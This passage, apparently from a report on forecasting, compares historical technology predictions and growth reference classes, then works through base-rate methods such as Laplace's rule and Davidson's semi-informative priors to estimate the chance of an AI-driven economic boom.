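Twenty-one years after Rutherford's speech, expectations of nuclear power had swung to the other extreme. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. Historians still disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei. Ordinary reactors now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and utilities still meter it. The reactors are expensive to build, although their fuel is cheap.

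In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. He had reason to think this possible, since fusion powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb had already released fusion energy. Holding a gas at millions of degrees inside a machine proved much harder. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies a public grid.

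American planners in the 1960s expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. The Anglo-French Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew as designed, but it burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only British Airways and Air France operated it, with fourteen aircraft between them. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that engineers would build such an aeroplane and still been wrong to expect it to change how most people travelled.

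Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected other abilities to follow. Machines still could not do all human work by 1985, so his forecast was wrong, but a version without the date would still be open. The same is true of forecasts about fusion, so some entries in the right-hand column of the table could yet move to the left.

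The historian Henry Adams extrapolated more boldly than any of them. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he derived a general law of accelerating progress from the rate at which coal output doubled, and concluded that by 2025 at the latest, the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Adams had seen what coal had done and assumed that progress would go on accelerating without limit, whereas Ricardo, writing less than a century earlier, had not seen what coal made possible even though his country already burned it on a large scale.

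### Railways and the internet

Some technologies transformed the economy but still ruined many of the people who had believed in them. The United States had about 9,000 miles of railway track in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 at the peak in 1916. Wachter and Wachter reject the common argument that the later abandonment of most of that track proves infrastructure booms are wasteful. They point out that the network kept growing for 26 years after 1890 and shrank only when cars and motorways took its traffic. A line laid in 1870 and closed in 1960 had carried trains for ninety years, so its closure is weak evidence of whether the original builders expected too much.

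The investors' losses are better evidence, and they came much sooner. In Britain, railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and Parliament had authorised thousands of miles of line that nobody built. In the United States, companies that owned about a quarter of the track went into receivership in the depression of the 1890s. Rival firms had often built lines between the same towns, and competition passed much of the benefit to passengers and shippers through lower fares and freight rates.

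The telecoms firms of the late 1990s repeated the pattern with fibre-optic cable. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the firms' investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP. Executives and officials justified it by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by eight, but doubling every 100 days multiplies it by nearly 2,000. Annual doubling is very fast, but a firm that planned for the higher figure would still build far too much. WorldCom, one of the firms that spread the claim, went bankrupt in 2002. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value.

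Forecasters who studied factories in the same decade made the opposite mistake. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) compared half a century of forecasts about US manufacturing technology with what happened. The internet spread much faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected, whereas the systems meant to integrate factory operations in the 1980s had fallen short. Whether people expected too much or too little of the internet therefore depends on which people and which predictions one considers. Investors correctly expected it to spread but misjudged how much cable it would need and who would make money from it.

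### Grading whole lists of forecasts

To avoid relying on anecdotes, we can check every item on a complete list of old forecasts, including the dull ones. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It names 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking.

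The panel judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. It gave the highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave some of the lowest to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Whether 45 percent is a poor score depends on how well the forecasters expected to do, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that they expected to do better. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. That sentence is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser looked at the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money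 bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they considered everything on the main list more likely than that, they gave each item a probability above 83 percent, but only 45 percent of the items came true.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. Those on computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while other fields scored below 50 percent. He suggested that steady improvement and falling costs in computing were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay drew a similar lesson from the same list in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone who in 1966 had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than occurred, and that electronics was the one large exception.

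Other researchers have graded wider collections of forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what followed. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used about 300 forecasts assembled in work for the US Department of Defense. Mullins, one of those colleagues, then applied the same method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. That study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), drew on 16 documents that also covered subjects such as population and the economy. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them.

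| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Panel's average rating was "good" or better | About 45 percent |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to being fulfilled | Less than half |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event happened close to the forecast date | 38–39 percent up to ten years ahead, 14 percent beyond |
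| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | Event happened close to the forecast date | About 35 percent overall, 37 percent for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76 percent |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of success. Fye et al. and Mullins counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the technology arrived in 1995, the forecast failed, just as it would have if the technology had never arrived.

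Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. A system counted if it had passed its final tests, gone on sale or entered experimental use in any technologically developed country. A forecast of supersonic airliners would have succeeded by that standard. They were stricter about wording, because they removed the forecasters' caveats and graded "it is possible that" as "it will". Like Albright, they found that forecasts of information technology did better. Scores averaged 0.87 for sensing, cyber and command systems and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. They cited their overall result in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) as evidence that such forecasts can guide NATO's research.

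The two studies that used the 30 percent rule also differ on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, but Mullins found success rates of 33 to 36 percent for forecasts ten, fifteen and thirty years ahead. The rule allows an error of three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one, which may raise the success rate of the longest forecasts. Mullins also could not verify 43 percent of the usable forecasts, and these may have differed from the rest.

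A success rate also depends on how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will keep rising. Open Philanthropy concluded that little can be learned from the old collections about how well people can forecast, because most include neither probabilities nor a simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare the results with. These objections apply to high and low scores alike.

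### Which way forecasters err

Forecasters who listed coming technologies have usually expected too much of them. Most of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" did not arrive in the century they were predicted for. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay by Odlyzko, accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but gives computers and wireless telephones as exceptions. The main exceptions in these sources are in electronics and communications, where costs had been falling for years. A forecaster can look for such a trend before a boom, although Adams's coal curve shows that extending one without limit can mislead.

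Errors in timing look more balanced. Mullins found, as did Fye and colleagues, that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. But researchers can measure a timing error only if the event has happened. Fusion power has not arrived, so the average excludes a forecast that it would arrive by 1975. If technologies that have not arrived counted as late, more forecasts would be too early than too late.

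Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that the status quo would continue and predictions of change. He also found that people were worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. In Mullins's collection, forecasts about the economy did worst, with 17 successes out of 91. A forecaster may therefore correctly predict what a machine will do but not how it will affect productivity.

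These studies can't show how often booms go unforeseen, because they all start from forecasts and so leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and say that failing to predict an important technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes. To measure such failures, a researcher would have to list the technologies that mattered most in, say, 2000 and then search forecasts from the 1960s for each one.

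In 1967, about thirty years before the internet boom, Kahn and Wiener predicted that businesses would use computers widely and that homes and firms around the world would be able to communicate cheaply. A planner who read their list then would have found both predictions labeled "very likely", the same label as human hibernation lasting months or years.

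## Choosing comparable cases and counting them

A base rate divides a number of cases by a number of years, and the forecaster chooses which cases and years to count. Karnofsky gives an example of how much this choice matters. He thinks the present century may be the most important in history, and a sceptic can reply that most centuries can't be. If humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, the chance for any one century is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation will last for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million without any new evidence about this century, because there are more centuries to count.

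The running example, a year between 2027 and 2046 in which US real GDP exceeds its earlier peak by at least 10 percent, also fits several reference classes. Their annual rates range from a few hundredths of a percent to more than 5 percent.

### Long episodes of fast growth

Wachter and Wachter list the largest sustained growth episodes in modern history and give the factor by which output per head rose in each. If output per head rises by a factor of m over n years, it grows by an average of m^(1/n) − 1 a year.

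| Episode | Factor | Years | Growth per year (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1840 | 1.7 | 80 | 0.7 |
| US railway era, 1850–1910 | 2.8 | 60 | 1.7 |
| US second industrial revolution, 1870–1920 | 2.4 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Japan, 1945–1970 | 10 | 25 | 9.6 |
| South Korea, 1960–1990 | 13 | 30 | 8.9 |
| Taiwan, 1960–1990 | 10 | 30 | 8.0 |
| Singapore, 1965–1990 | 8 | 25 | 8.7 |
| China, 1990–2020 | 10 | 30 | 8.0 |
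| US IT boom, 1995–2005 | 1.5 | 10 | 4.1 |

The figure for the IT boom looks too high. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) puts growth in US output per head at about 2.0 percent a year since the 1950s, or a factor of 1.2 in a decade. Even total GDP was only about 40 percent higher in 2005 than in 1995, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures, and the population grew by about 11 percent over the same period. Output per head therefore rose by a factor of about 1.26, or 2.3 percent a year, which barely counts as a boom.

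Japan's figure starts just after the war, when output per head was roughly half its 1940 level, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The first doubling in the tenfold rise therefore only restored what the war had destroyed. The remaining fivefold rise works out at about 6.6 percent a year.

All five Asian economies were also catching up with richer countries. A poor country can buy machines designed elsewhere, copy methods that already work and move farm workers into factories, so its growth depends mainly on how fast it can invest and learn. Its growth slows as it runs out of things to copy. Countries at the technological frontier have to wait for new inventions, and their output per head has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). At that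 pace, the United States would need 130 years to match South Korea's growth over thirty years.

The Asian episodes show that an economy can grow by 8 or 9 percent a year for decades if it has enough proven techniques to adopt. Someone who expects AI to supply new techniques quickly enough for similar growth might want to keep these episodes in the reference class. But the estimate would then depend mostly on that forecast about AI, and counting past cases would add little.

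Wachter and Wachter also compare these episodes with their factor of 2.7 for an AI boom, but that factor covers only the AI sector. In their model, the boom adds only about 5 percent to GDP by the end of the decade, so the 2.7 isn't comparable to South Korea's factor of 13.

To turn the list into a rate, a forecaster needs the number of years without a new episode. If she merges the two overlapping US episodes, she has three frontier booms in the 266 years from 1760 to 2025, or 1.1 percent a year. If she leaves out the IT boom, the rate falls to 0.8 percent. If she also starts counting in 1700 rather than 1760, when the first boom began, it falls to 0.6 percent.

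Adding the Asian episodes would give eight cases in 266 years, or 3 percent a year, close to the 4 percent that Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices. The agreement would mean nothing, because the count divides successes from seven countries by 266 calendar years instead of counting each country's years separately. If 150 countries each had eighty years after 1945 in which to produce a growth miracle, five miracles would be a rate of 0.04 percent a year for each country.

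### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that starts out crude, improves for a long time and ends up with many uses across the economy. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in *Economic Transformations* (2005). Their list runs from the domestication of plants, more than 10,000 years ago, to nanotechnology, which they expected in the 21st century.

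The other 23 had all arrived by 2000, a rate of 0.2 percent a year over about 11,000 years. But 13 of them arrived after 1750: the steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology. Thirteen in 250 years is 5.2 percent a year. Seven arrived in the twentieth century, a rate of 7 percent a year.

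The count also depends on where one technology stops and another starts. Someone who treats the railway and the steamship as uses of the steam engine, and the motor vehicle and the aeroplane as uses of the internal combustion engine, counts nine technologies since 1750, or 3.6 percent a year. Invention probably did speed up, but people also remember recent technologies in more detail, so such a list is likely to divide twentieth-century technologies more finely than medieval ones.

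This class has the most cases, but they are the least like the running example. Seven general-purpose technologies arrived in the twentieth century, and frontier growth stayed near 2 percent a year. None of the computer, lean production, the internet or biotechnology produced a year that would pass the test. The steady 2 percent may even come from such technologies arriving one after another, in which case the next one would only keep growth at that rate.

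### Changes in the growth rate of the world economy

A much longer record contains bigger changes. The economist Robin Hanson studied estimates of world product, the total output of humanity, over two million years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described this history as a few modes of growth, each with its own steady doubling time. He combined the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new one, y, using the formula

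total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two modes add up. A large a makes the change from one mode to the next sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, two modes that helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world product it added |
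|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Growth became about 240 times faster with farming and about 150 times faster with industry. After another change on that scale, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson admits that this sounds fantastic, but adds that a correct forecast of the earlier changes would have sounded just as fantastic. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

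His model gives much less information about when the next mode will start. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, its successor was due in 1976 or 1996. Measuring each mode by its own growth, instead of by the growth of total output, gives 2067 or 2075. An alternative model with four modes gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. Hanson also fitted both models to data that stopped in 1900. World product grew by a factor of 37 over the following century. The four-mode model predicted 35, but the model in the table, which he prefers, predicted only 22, mainly because it dated the dominance of industry to 2060.

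The preferred model also doesn't fit growth since then. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, so world growth should be climbing towards that level even without a new mode. Instead, growth has slowed. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

There have been two changes in the 12,000 years since farming began, a rate of about 0.02 percent a year. But if the arrival of a new mode depends on how large or advanced the economy has become, the forecaster should count doublings instead of years. The table shows the same two changes in about 26 doublings. At 19 years per doubling, that is one change about every 240 years, or 0.4 percent a year, more than twenty times the rate from counting years.

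In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted one accelerating curve to the record instead of several modes. On this curve, the larger the economy is, the faster it grows. Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

Roodman added random shocks to the curve and simulated thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, again arrives at 2047 and contrasts it with the more common expectation that world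 growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

Infinite output is impossible, so the model can at most be right about the acceleration before something stops it. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50 percent chance that world growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043. If the United States shared in that growth, the running example would have at least an even chance of happening, equivalent to a 3.4 percent chance in each of the twenty years.

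Hanson and Roodman therefore disagree about how many cases there are. Hanson counts two great changes, farming and industry, while Roodman's model treats both as fluctuations around a single growth curve, which leaves no breaks to count. Yet Roodman's own test is evidence for at least one break. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of its simulations. When he repeated the test for later dates, the model also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, and it overestimated growth since 1990. A change of mode in the nineteenth century, followed by steadier growth, would produce errors like these.

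But Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and only 54 data points, so a close fit is not surprising. Many of the points are also partly guesses. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people living on 400 dollars a year each, and the next figure comes 5,000 years later. His range of 16 years either way does not allow for the curve having the wrong shape. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that his model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and concludes that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than it may appear to.

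Accelerating curves have also failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended one for world population and, apparently as a joke, announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. We can't tell from the record which curve is right, because there are only two or three cases and the ancient data are poor, but it is still good evidence that the growth rate of the world economy can change a great deal.

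### Breaks in an economic regime

Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, was estimating whether faster science does more good than harm. His method works only while past trends remain a guide to the future, and a major economic break could change that, so he needed an annual probability for such a break. He cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only one large break in the productivity trend since the Industrial Revolution, in the 1930s. Clancy dates that revolution to 1700, which makes one break in about 300 years, or 0.3 percent a year.

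When an estimate rests on a single case, small decisions change it a lot. Starting the count in 1900 would raise the rate to 0.8 percent. Counting the Industrial Revolution as a break would double Clancy's figure to about 0.6 percent. The break of the 1930s did not produce a year that would count in the running example.

Clancy adds 0.08 percent a year for human extinction from causes other than AI and 1.6 percent for transformative AI, which brings his total to about 2 percent a year. He chose the AI figure, which is four-fifths of the total, after looking at the opinions of an Open Philanthropy panel rather than by counting past cases, so the total is mostly a forecast about AI and not a historical base rate. The panel's members gave AI with general human abilities a chance of between 10 and 45 percent by 2043, which corresponds to between 0.5 and 2.9 percent a year. He also used a forecasting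 tournament on catastrophic risks to estimate the chance that the present regime ends, and got a much lower range of 0.05 to 0.7 percent a year.

### From the class to the forecast

| Reference class | Cases | Annual rate (percent) | At least one in 20 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier growth episodes | 3 in 266 years | 1.1 | 20 |
| General-purpose technologies since 1750 | 13 in 250 years | 5.2 | 66 |
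| World growth modes (Hanson), counted in doublings | 2 in about 26 doublings | 0.4 | 8 |
| Accelerating world growth (Roodman) | One fitted curve | At least 3.4 | At least 50 |
| Breaks in the productivity trend (Clancy) | 1 in about 300 years | 0.3 | 6 |

These are rates for different events, and most of those events would not bring a year of 10 percent growth. The forecaster has to multiply each rate by the share of cases that would:

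annual probability of the example = annual rate of the class × share of cases that bring 10 percent growth

If one frontier boom in ten did so, the first row would give 0.11 percent a year, or about 2 percent over the twenty years. The second row would give almost the same answer if one general-purpose technology in fifty did so. Two forecasters who start from very different classes can therefore reach similar estimates if both apply the second step.

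The share of cases that led to a boom is hardest to estimate in the class with the most cases. None of the 13 recent general-purpose technologies clearly lifted a frontier economy to 10 percent growth, but zero out of so few cases doesn't prove that the true share is zero. A new growth mode of the kind Hanson describes would almost certainly produce growth that fast, but he has only two past changes from which to estimate how often new modes arrive.

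### Steady growth as the default

Many economists would start from steady growth of about 2 percent a year per head instead of counting comparable cases. They have a strong case, because frontier growth has stayed close to that rate for more than a century, through two world wars, a depression, electrification and the computer, and shows no sign of speeding up. Predicting 2 percent at the start of each decade since 1950 would have worked well. Even Karnofsky counts this record as a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI before 2036.

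However, the steady period is short, and growth was much slower before it. A British forecaster in 1840 who assumed that the growth rate of the previous eighty years was permanent would have been badly wrong. Karnofsky suggests that the lack of acceleration over the last 200 years may be a "blip". *A note on historical economic growth* describes the main rival view, in which history consists of separate phases, but there too the present rate is only the rate of the latest phase.

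Growth may also have stayed steady at 2 percent partly by luck. Clancy cites the economist Charles Jones, who attributes about half of US growth per head since the 1950s to changes that can't continue forever, such as more years of schooling and a larger share of the population in work. Without them, growth would be about 1 percent a year. That is a reason to expect growth below 2 percent in the future. Roodman adds that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which is a reason to allow for much faster growth too.

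Two percent is therefore a sensible middle estimate for the next decade or two, but we can't use it to judge how likely the extremes are. Even with a 0.5 percent chance of a change each year, 125 years without one would be slightly more likely than not.

### Rules for choosing a class

A forecaster who tries several reference classes can keep whichever one gives the base rate she wants. To prevent this, she should write down the class before she works out its rate, including what counts as a case, when the count starts and whether it is in years, doublings or countries. She needs a reason for the start date other than the first success, because counting from a success always overstates the rate. If she already knows the history, as most people who study booms do, she can ask someone who doesn't know what she expects to apply her definition.

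She should then report several classes, including any that count against her view. It is better to give each class a weight, with a reason, than to average them, because the average depends on how many similar classes she happened to include. In the running example, frontier episodes deserve more weight than Asian miracles because the United States has no leading economy to catch up with. The two models of world growth deserve some weight, but not enough to decide the answer.

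Each class also needs a note of what it leaves out. For frontier episodes, the note might read: "This class covers long booms in the leading economy since 1700. It excludes catch-up growth and recoveries from war or depression. It provides no evidence about a technology that could do research by itself, since no past case had one." Such a technology might justify a higher probability than the class gives, but the forecaster should make that adjustment as a separate step, with its own evidence, so that a reader who doubts it can remove it.

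## Calculating and updating a probability from few or no cases

When there have been no cases, dividing the number of cases by the number of years gives zero whether the record covers three years or 300, although the longer record is much stronger evidence that cases are rare. A better method starts with a probability above zero and lowers it with each year without a case.

AI research is a good example. People usually date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and AI has not caused a technological boom in the 70 years since. Each year can count as a trial that succeeds if a boom starts, which gives 70 trials without a success. The probabilities calculated from this record are for any AI boom, including one without a year of 10 percent growth, so the probability that AI causes such a year can't be higher than these.

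### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A belief held before seeing a piece of evidence is called a prior, and the belief held after taking that evidence into account is called a posterior.

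Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. The forecaster multiplies the prior weight of each possible p by the chance that this p would have produced the evidence, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. After n failures and no successes, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 70 failures it is about 50 percent if p is 1 percent, but only 0.06 percent if p is 10 percent, so the high values of p lose nearly all their weight. The average of p under the new weights is her probability for the next trial:

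probability of success on the next trial = 1 / (n + 2)

If the record contains S successes, the numerator becomes S + 1. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. After 70 years without a success, it gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4 percent, for a success in the next year.

To calculate the chance of a boom in the next twenty years, the forecaster has to account for each further quiet year lowering her estimate, to 1/73, 1/74 and so on. The chance of no boom is therefore 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91, which simplifies to 71/91, or 78 percent. That leaves a 22 percent chance of at least one boom. If she had treated 1.4 percent as a known, fixed rate, she would have got 24 percent.

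The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values of p close to 0 and 1, on the view that many things happen either almost never or almost always. Using it is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to the record. The probability is then 0.5/71, or 0.7 percent, for the next year and about 12 percent for the next twenty years. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but the Jeffreys prior gives roughly half the probability that the other does.

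### How high the rate could be

The rule of three gives an upper limit on an event's probability without using a prior. If the event has not happened in n trials, the highest probability per trial, p, that fits the record reasonably well is about 3/n. At that probability, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no events in n trials. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

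For 70 years without a boom, the rule gives an upper limit of 4.3 percent a year, and the exact calculation gives 4.2. The record therefore does not quite rule out an annual probability of 4 percent, which Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices. At that rate, the chance of seeing no boom in 70 years would be 5.7 percent. Their figure also applies to the years after 2030, so it could be right even if the rate has been much lower until now.

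The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. A true rate of 0.01 percent would fit the record even better than 4 percent does, and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

### Two faults in Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule starts with a one-half chance of success on the first trial. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50 percent chance of an AI boom within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Anyone at the Dartmouth workshop could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The years without a boom since then have lowered the estimate, but it is still higher than if it had started at a sensible level.

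Giving equal weight to every possible value of p is hard to defend. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online essay, points out that it makes a p between 0 and 0.0001 exactly as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But we know of many processes that succeed only in rare circumstances, and they all belong in the first interval. Laplace's sunrise example has a similar problem, because knowing why the sun rises is much better evidence than a count of past sunrises. According to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, he assumed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that it would rise again.

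The other fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One counts a single trial of a decade and gets a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten trials of a year and gets 48 percent. In the AI record the difference used to be very large, but it has mostly disappeared:

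| Length of a trial | Boom within 10 years, judged in 1956 (percent) | Boom within 20 years, judged in 2026 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 50 | 20 |
| Year | 91 | 22.0 |
| Month | 99 | 22.2 |

### A rule that does not depend on the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil treat time as continuous instead of dividing it into separate trials. Events arrive at an unknown average rate, λ, and the prior for λ has to stay the same whether the forecaster measures time in years or months. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets that condition. It makes a rate between 0.1 and 1 percent a year as likely as one between 1 and 10 percent.

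If the record contains no events, however, this prior still puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and the probability of an event comes out as zero. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does. For S events in T years, the result is

probability of no event in the next t years = (T / (T + t))^(S + 1)

For AI, the chance of no boom within twenty years is 70/90, so the chance of a boom is again 22 percent. Dividing Laplace's trials into shorter and shorter periods makes the result approach the same answer.

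If the forecaster starts her record at the first event, the record was certain to include that event, so she uses S as the exponent instead of S + 1. The record of three frontier booms since 1760 starts this way, so the chance of another within twenty years is 1 − (266/286)³, or 20 percent. Starting in 1700, a date that doesn't depend on when a boom happened, gives 21 percent.

The revised formula is still too optimistic early on. After any period without an event, it gives a 50 percent chance that the event will happen within another period of the same length. After 70 years without the event, that means even odds by 2096, which is at least arguable, but after only one year, in 1957, it would have meant even odds for 1958. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works badly when success should take a long time and the record is still short.

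### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report written for Open Philanthropy in 2021, dealt with the early optimism directly. His event was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. AGI and an AI boom are different events, since either could come without the other, but the arithmetic is the same for both. It needs four inputs:

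- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting point. The smaller v is, the faster failures lower her estimate.
- The start date is the time before which failures are almost no evidence about later trials.
- The trial definition settles what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year or a given percentage increase in research.

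After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets N to 2 and v to 0.5. Davidson's central choice was a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success. After 70 failures, the probability for the next year is then 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27 percent. The table shows how much the result depends on the first-trial probability when the number of virtual successes is kept at one.

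| First-trial probability | Next year (percent) | Next 20 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4 | 22 |
| 1/50 | 0.83 | 14 |
| 1/100 | 0.59 | 11 |
| 1/300 | 0.27 | 5 |
| 1/1000 | 0.09 | 2 |

Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at four reference classes, and he considered the arguments from all of them fairly weak.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
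| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | A 25 percent chance of success within 100 years, or, more optimistically, 50 percent within 50 | 1/300 to 1/50 |
| Technologies under development in 2020 | A higher value would predict too many transformative technologies each decade | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been about two | Below 1/130 |
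| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved in a given year | About 1/170 |

He thought the top row the most relevant. The conjectures had the best data, but solving one has little in common with building AGI.

To choose the number of virtual successes, he asked which updates look reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate drops to 1/600, a large fall for a delay that was not very surprising. With 10, it drops only to 1/105, as if 50 years of failure were hardly evidence. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, which give 1/200 and 1/150.

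The choice of start date has a modest effect on the estimate. Davidson considered starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to that of a human brain first became affordable. That leaves 26 failures instead of 70, but with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate for the next year rises only from 0.27 to 0.31 percent. He also considered starting in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to save themselves work. Counting every ancient year as a full trial would make the estimate tiny, so he gave less weight to years when technology advanced slowly. The millennia before 1956 then counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years.

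Under the formula, 70 years without success are only a weak reason to consider success unlikely. If the starting estimate is 1/300 per year, they lower it only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5 percent chance by 2036 either had other evidence or must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

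The formula also makes high estimates hard to reach from the record alone. With one virtual success, the annual estimate after 70 failures is always below 1/70, or 1.4 percent. An estimate of 4 percent would need at least about three virtual successes and a very optimistic starting point. Someone who estimates 4 percent therefore needs other evidence, such as the share prices the Wachters use.

### Counting research and computation instead of years

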